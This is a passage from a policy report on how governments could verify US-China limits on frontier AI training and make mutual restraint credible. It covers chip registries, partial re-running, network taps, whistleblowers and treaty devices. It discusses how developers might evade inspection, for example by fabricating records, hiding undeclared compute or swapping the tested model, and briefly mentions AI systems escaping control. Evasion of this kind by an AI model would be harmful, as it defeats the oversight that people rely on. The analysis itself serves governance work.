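5. The cluster reports only whether the results match closely enough.

If 1% of the segments are false, repeating 100 of them gives about a 63% chance of including a false one, and repeating 300 gives a 95% chance. But a developer might fabricate records that pass the comparison, so Baker and colleagues recommend further tests for fabrication.

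The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to build. Each government would have to believe that the cluster gives accurate answers and doesn't leak the model. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may come to guard their AI code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets.

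Re-running confirms that the declared work took place, but the developer may have done other work too. Inspectors can check for this by using power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total work, then subtracting the declared work. If a site has 10,000 chips and the estimate could be off by 5%, about 4.4 million chip-hours could go unexplained over a year. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is enough for about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is above a limit of 10^24 but below one of 10^25. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained chip-hours would be enough to exceed both limits.

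### Records from chips and networks

A chip could also keep its own records. Security features would restrict it to approved system software, which would log the code, data and weights used to produce each result. The chip would then sign the log with its secret key. The log would give inspectors the most direct view of what the chip had run, but only if the government being inspected could not tamper with the chip.

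That condition is hard to meet. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies. A hardware flaw is usually permanent, so the chips may have to be replaced. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that building governance features into new chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of those chips into use would take another four years.

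Separate monitoring devices would be quicker to introduce. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should have produced. The most thorough taps would require changes to proprietary equipment, and monitoring every chip would take millions of devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The recordings are only raw evidence of how the chips were used, and inspectors would still have to compare them with the declarations and the rules.

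Another option is to put a small secure processor next to each existing chip and seal both in a box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think this would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install.

Much of the apparent disagreement about timing comes from comparing estimates for new chips with estimates for added devices. Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to verify rules for data centres within a few years of serious effort, using special-purpose devices and a data centre that both sides have checked. Ansari's longer timetable, a total of five and a half to eight years, is for features inside the chips.

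### Testing the right model

A developer that promises to test models before release could submit one model for testing and release another. Comparing fingerprints of the weights would show whether the two models are the same. The tests could run inside a protected part of a chip, which would hide the weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

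Even a secure procedure can prove only that a particular model passed a particular test. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, so a dangerous model might pass. Outsiders can also learn little by testing products on sale, because a developer may use its most capable models internally, including for AI research.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with rewards and protection for employees who report violations. Even staff who intend to lie in interviews might reveal information by accident.

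If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. Governments can also choose loyal people and watch them closely, which lowers the chance for everyone at once. AI may shrink these teams further by taking over engineering work. A promise to limit automated research is particularly vulnerable to this, because the more a developer breaks the promise, the fewer people the developer may need.

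Staff may be the most useful source for checking incident reporting. Technical records could confirm the details of a known incident, but inspectors need a reason to search for one that nobody has reported.

### Readiness, delay and secrecy

The next table compares the methods. Its readiness estimates come mostly from Scher and Thiergart and from Ansari, and its detection lags are rough inferences from how each method works.

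| Method | Readiness | Likely detection lag | Secrets exposed | Principal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and tracking | Under a year for the registry | Until the next count, or days with cameras | Number and location of chips | Chips made before tracking began |
| Satellites and power records | Available now | Months for large sites, perhaps never for small ones | Site locations and electricity use | Small or disguised sites |
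| On-site inspection | Available now | Days if inspectors stay on site | Layout and equipment | Cannot show what chips are calculating |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Possible with modified existing equipment | Days | Network layout | Training methods that need little communication |
| Partial re-running | Needs research and a trusted cluster | Weeks after the work | Code, data and weights, if the cluster leaks | Undeclared work |
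| Signed records from chips | 5.5–8 years | Hours or days | Code, data and weights, if security fails | Tampering with the chip |
| Network taps and added processors | 2–3 years for added processors, with taps still needing research | Hours or days | Data passing between chips | Chips without the devices |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Available now | Weeks to years | Whatever staff disclose | Small, loyal teams |

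Detecting a training run within days may still be too slow. A site with 100,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in three days, and the trained model would still exist after inspectors discovered the run.

### How much could escape the checks

The optimistic case rests on frontier AI's need for many chips and a lot of power. As long as a few companies make all the advanced chips, states can track new ones, and a country that starts with few hidden chips can't easily add more. Harack and colleagues also designed their proposals for difficult conditions, assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that treaties might still need to cover.

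Sceptics can point out that most of these methods don't yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined government's attempts to evade them. The chips already in circulation also matter more as algorithms improve, because a given ability takes less computation. If the computation required halved every year, after ten years a developer could do with about 10^24 operations what once took 10^27. To keep restricting the same ability, states would have to lower their limit about a thousandfold and find sites with 100 chips instead of 100,000.

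Work on existing models is even harder to monitor. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Someone who obtains a copy can train it further without repeating the original training run. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for this, which 100 chips could reach in about a month. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation when running it, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Scher and Thiergart mainly propose keeping weights inside closely monitored data centres, but that can't recover copies that are already outside.

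The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different promises. States could probably verify a high limit on training at declared data centres within a few years, if they allowed inspectors in and paid for the equipment. To verify a low limit, or a limit on the scope of automated research, states would have to account for much smaller amounts of computation and know its purpose. Baker and colleagues accept that, as the computation needed for training falls, it will probably become impossible to prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences, before the same abilities become widely available.

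## Which devices could support mutual AI restraint

Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit its AI development if the other does. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to one American official, their leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These promises are much easier to keep than a limit on training, and they depend less on the devices states use in place of an enforcer.

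### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At a summit in Washington soon afterwards, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold the next AI dialogue by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

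Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The closest statement in the Chinese account was Xi's general remark that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling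 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the second round of the dialogue was set for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

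The two governments are still competing over AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. China also has military reasons to keep developing AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries.

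### Restraint that needs no partner

A state needs a device to make its promise credible only if it would otherwise want to break that promise. Suppose testing AI models before release costs a country 2 units a month in delayed products, and prevents 3 units of harm at home and 1 in a rival country. The country gains 1 unit by testing, whatever the rival does. If testing prevented only 1.5 units of harm at home, the country would lose 0.5 by testing alone, but would gain 0.5 if the rival also tested and so spared it 1 unit of harm. It needs assurance about the rival only in the second case.

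The incident channel is mostly of the first kind. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government trying to do so has good reason to use the channel. It has less reason to report an accident nobody else has noticed, particularly if the report would reveal a secret project.

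Keeping humans in control of military decisions also benefits the state that does it, because no commander wants weapons that pick the wrong target. But those benefits may look small in a war. Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and an army that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that doesn't. States can therefore keep this promise most easily in peacetime, when it matters least, and outsiders can hardly check it at any time.

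The larger a country's lead, the longer it can slow development alone before a rival catches up. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, estimates in its proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

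The United States could therefore spend a month or two testing and securing a new model without falling behind, though it would give up part of the lead that Bessent counts on. A year-long pause would require China to join. China can't delay the most advanced systems by pausing alone, because it doesn't build them.

### How quickly the other side would have to respond

The two-state model gives a rough idea of how fast each country would have to catch cheating on a joint pause. With monthly periods and illustrative values of R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and d = 0.9, restraint holds with a detection lag of up to six months if a cheater's advantage ends as soon as the other side responds. Nobody has measured what either government would gain or lose.

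A monthly discount factor of 0.9 describes a very impatient government, which values a benefit a year away at only 28% of the same benefit today. With an annual factor of 0.9, the limit would be 78 months. The monthly factor may still be the better guide if governments doubt that the pause will last, because a 10% chance each month that an election, a crisis or a breakthrough ends it has the same effect as discounting by 10% a month.

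Six months could also be a long time in AI. If capability doubles every four months, a cheater that goes unnoticed for six gets 1.5 doublings, which makes its systems about 2.8 times as capable as when it started. What this is worth depends on how long the head start lasts. Suppose it gives the cheater an extra g a month after the other side responds, but only for M months. Restraint then holds if

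d^L ≥ (T − R)/[T − P − g(1 − d^M)].

The table uses g = 2.5, which is large enough to defeat any verification system if the head start is permanent.

| How long the head start lasts after the response | Longest detection lag at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| It ends at once | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | Less than a month |
| Permanently | None |

Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about which row is right. If Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of American ones despite restrictions on chips, head starts in AI have so far been fairly short. But followers catch up partly by learning from what the leader releases, which they couldn't do if the leading project were secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal also discusses a possible feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce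 far more capable successors within months or a few years. The first country to enter such a loop might never lose its lead.

The two countries would also fear different outcomes. The United States has a seven-month lead, which China would nearly erase by cheating for six months while the United States stood still. If the United States cheated for six months instead, its lead would grow to 13 months.

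### What each device could do

The next table applies the four questions to seven devices. It assumes that the two countries have promised to keep training runs below a high limit and have let inspectors into their declared data centres.

| Device | Can the other side tell whether the condition is met? | Effect on the lag | Effect on a lasting gain | Will the response follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
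| Conditional target | Only if the target states a number | None | None | Doubtful, because each government judges for itself |
| Conditional statute | Yes, if the law names a measurable trigger and a judge | Adds time for an official finding | None | Likely, unless lawmakers repeal it |
| Release clause | Needs evidence of a breach | Adds any notice period | Limits further losses only | Very likely, because it frees the state that responds |
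| Phased steps | Each step needs its own check | None | Small, unless the gain also comes in steps | Likely, because withholding a step is cheap |
| Penalty | Needs a finding that other states accept | Adds time for a ruling | Offsets it if large enough | Doubtful against a great power |
| Deposit | Needs a judge | Adds time for a ruling | Offsets it up to the size of the deposit | Likely, if a neutral party holds it |
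| Chip access in return for verified conduct | The supplier decides | Short if the supplier rents out chips | May increase it | Likely, unless the supplier needs the sales |

Inspectors have to find any hidden data centre, because these devices only change what happens after one is found.

A conditional target would be the easiest device to announce. "We will train no model with more than 10^27 operations if China accepts the same limit" is much clearer than the pledges made at Copenhagen. But it may not restrict both countries equally, because a developer with better algorithms gets a more capable model from the same computation, and the country that is ahead reaches the limit first. Each government could also wait for the other to act, unless both promises were set to take effect on the same day.

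#### Release and phased steps

A government's threat to resume development is easy to believe because the government probably wants to resume anyway. The threat is weaker if the treaty makes the government wait a long time first. Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before they withdraw. He reasons that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could stay ahead of an outsider that started to build one.

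That notice period makes sense against an outsider but not against a member that cheats. If inspectors take three months to find a violation and the compliant state must then wait another four, it responds after seven months, which in the illustration is too late even if the cheater has no lasting gain. A treaty would therefore need a separate clause letting a state suspend its limits at once when it had evidence of cheating. Such a clause would also make it easier to leave on a pretext, as the dispute over the INF Treaty showed.

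Phased steps would suit the early stages of an agreement. The two countries could compare testing methods, then declare their chips, then open one data centre each to inspectors, and only then limit training. Each step gives away little and lets each country see whether the other is serious. But a state can start a secret training run at any stage, and the gain from it comes all at once. Pausing for a month at a time wouldn't solve this, because if detection takes six months, the compliant state will have renewed the pause five times before it learns that the other never stopped.

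#### Penalties and deposits

Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an AI agreement, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United States and China do have some material penalties available. Their AI dialogue already takes place under the trade talks, in which each plans to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. Either could restore those tariffs if the other cheated, and lift them again later. However, a 10% tariff on $30 billion of goods comes to at most $3 billion a year, which is unlikely to deter a government that expects to gain a decisive technology.

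A deposit has the same problem of size. For a permanent gain of 2.5 and a one-period lag, the minimum deposit calculated earlier was 6.5, which is more than two months of a state's total benefit from mutual restraint. A state could afford this if that benefit, R, is worth $10 billion a month, but it could not realistically post a large enough deposit if cheating could bring military dominance.

States could instead put their AI chips at stake. Finke cites proposals under which members of an agreement would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt development by withholding its key. This is closer to escrow than a cash deposit would be, because it takes away what a cheater needs to continue. Members could respond almost immediately after detecting a violation. The arrangement would also reduce the lasting gain from cheating, since a cheater needs chips to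 run a model as well as to train it.

But a key has no effect on chips outside the system. A government might also use its key in an unrelated quarrel and shut down systems that the other country's hospitals and banks depend on. Few governments would accept that risk, and the secure hardware such a key requires is probably years away. Finke's own analysis assumes that states don't have it.

#### Paying with access to chips

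The United States controls access to chips that China has wanted, so it could offer better access in return for verified restraint. The access it now allows is not worth much to China. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few while China tries to build its own. An offer that changed China's conduct would probably have to include better chips, which China would also need in order to cheat.

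Renting out chips in exchange for restraint is safer than selling them, because the owner can cut off access. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, 100,000 H100-class chips take 289 days to perform 10^27 operations. If a Chinese developer rented them in a data centre abroad and the owner cut off access after 60 days, the run would be about a fifth complete. A developer that had bought the chips could finish it. Rented chips also stay where the owner can monitor them. The American rules of 16 November restrict this kind of access, so for now US policy closes off the safer option while still allowing some sales.

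Any such benefit also has to depend on restraint. If the United States would sell the chips anyway for commercial reasons, or if China could smuggle them in, China would get them without changing its behaviour.

### A law modelled on the nuclear testing ban

Congress could write a condition into American law, as it did with nuclear tests in 1992. The hypothetical version below is meant to correct the faults of that law.

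1. **Restraint.** Nobody in the United States may train a model with more than 10^27 operations.
2. **Trigger.** The ban lapses if China carries out a training run above that limit, or refuses an agreed inspection for 60 days.
3. **Judge.** A commission of technical experts, with access to intelligence, must publish a finding within 30 days of receiving evidence. Congress can overrule it.
4. **Return.** The ban comes back if the commission finds that China has kept within the limit for six months.
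5. **Expiry.** The law ends after two years unless Congress renews it.

Unlike the 1992 law, this version names a judge and a single rival, so a training run in a third country would not free the United States to race against China. A refused inspection also counts as a trigger, so China can't benefit from keeping inspectors out.

The limit has an expiry date because it would become outdated as algorithms improve. But a fixed date creates problems that Finke describes for treaties. Developers that expect the limit to end can spend the last months preparing to expand, and its opponents know when to lobby.

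The law's largest weakness is detection. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and seismic stations around the world record it within minutes. A training run leaves no comparable signal, and China would go on benefiting from American restraint for as long as nobody noticed its own run. Let p be the chance that the law stays in force if China complies, and u the chance that the United States detects a violation. If American restraint is worth v to China and its own restraint costs it k, the law gives China a reason to comply only if

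p × u × v > k.

The more temporary the law looks, the better the United States must be at detecting violations. With v = 10 and k = 4, its chance of detecting a violation must exceed 40% if the law is sure to last, 50% if there is a one in five chance that Congress will repeal it anyway, and 80% if the chance of repeal is one in two.

The law would also leave the United States holding back alone until China reciprocated. If China kept developing for six months before the ban lapsed, the American lead would shrink from seven months to about one, and American developers would need time to restart. Naming only China is another weakness, because a company could move its training to a third country.

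Such a law seems unlikely to pass soon, because Trump could veto it and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Republicans did badly in the November 2026 midterm elections, and some Democrats want to go further. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. As VOA quotes her, she doesn't make this conditional on anything China does. An unconditional pause avoids having to judge China's conduct, but it also gives China no reason to change that conduct.

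### Two proposals for a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go much further than a limit of 10^27 operations, banning training runs above 10^24 and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Several existing models already exceed the higher limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using current models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these would let developers do more with the computation still allowed.

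Small sites could exceed such a low limit, so the proposal would ban groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A violator would have to connect many such groups or hide a larger one.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. Other countries would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under the threat of sanctions. These incentives and penalties could work on a country that can't risk defying both great powers. They would do much less to restrain the United States or China, since neither would accept punishment from a council it helps to run. The agreement between those two would depend on fast verification and on each side's ability to resume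 development.

The institute's researchers think that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They accept that the political will doesn't yet exist, and they would build up to the full agreement in stages. They also accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement.

Finke considers how such an agreement should end, which affects whether states will join, since a government may refuse a pause that it can't see a way out of. He looks at arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and finds that none set out specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

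He considers several conditions for raising a limit on computation:

- **A fixed date** is easy to verify but may arrive before AI is any safer.
- **A council of experts** could judge whether the risk has fallen. But governments may weigh the dangers differently from the experts, and some would resent giving up the decision.
- **A list of technical problems**, like the prize problems that mathematicians set, would be clearer. Developers might then solve the listed problems without making their systems much safer.

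Finke recommends combining a fixed-term limit with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During the term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. This lets governments start before they agree on what "safe" means, but it also postpones that argument to a time when some of them may badly want the limit lifted.

He ranks a condition's accuracy (how well it tracks the real danger) above its verifiability (whether everyone can tell when it has been met). He bases this on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and he expects verifiability to matter more if they are less afraid. Statements by Trump and Bessent suggest that governments are less afraid. For now, a crude condition that both sides can check, such as a date or a number of operations, probably has better prospects than an accurate one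 that they would argue over.

### Whether rivalry rules restraint out

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. The argument that rivalry makes restraint unworkable goes further than this forecast. A country can use a lead in AI to defend itself, as Bessent says, so restraint exposes it to attack as well as costing it money. Its rival can cheat with little chance of being caught. If cheating gives the rival a permanent lead, the state that kept its pledge can't catch up by resuming development later.

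The argument applies most strongly to a low limit on training or a ban on automated AI research, where detection is slowest and the possible gain is largest. None of the seven devices could sustain such an agreement today. The argument applies less to a high limit with inspections, and hardly at all to the incident channel, which exists because the two countries are rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles during the Cold War without trusting each other, but each kept enough weapons to destroy the other, which limited the damage a violation could do. It isn't clear that any level of AI capability offers the same protection.

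An unequal starting position makes a deal harder to design, because stopping now would keep China behind, while letting China catch up first would give away the United States' lead. As in the two-state model, the worse a country's terms are, the sooner the other must be able to catch it cheating for it to keep its promise. Chan sees one advantage in the present gap, because Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk.

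The rivalry argument also requires that a state which races ahead gets something it wants. Suppose that any race, by one country or both, gives each an expected loss of 1 a month, because the systems might escape control or help someone build a biological weapon. In the illustration, T falls from 5 to 4 and P from 1 to 0, while R stays at 3. The longest tolerable detection lag rises from six months to 13. With an expected loss of 2 a month, cheating yields no more than restraint even before the other side responds, and neither country needs an enforcer.

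This would affect what governments do only if they believed in the danger. In a 2023 survey cited in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, 38% of the researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Neither Trump nor Xi has said anything comparable. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods may therefore matter more than its modest terms suggest. If American and Chinese experts ran the same tests on their own models and found the same dangerous abilities, each government would have better evidence of what it risked by racing, and some evidence that the other government knew the risks too.
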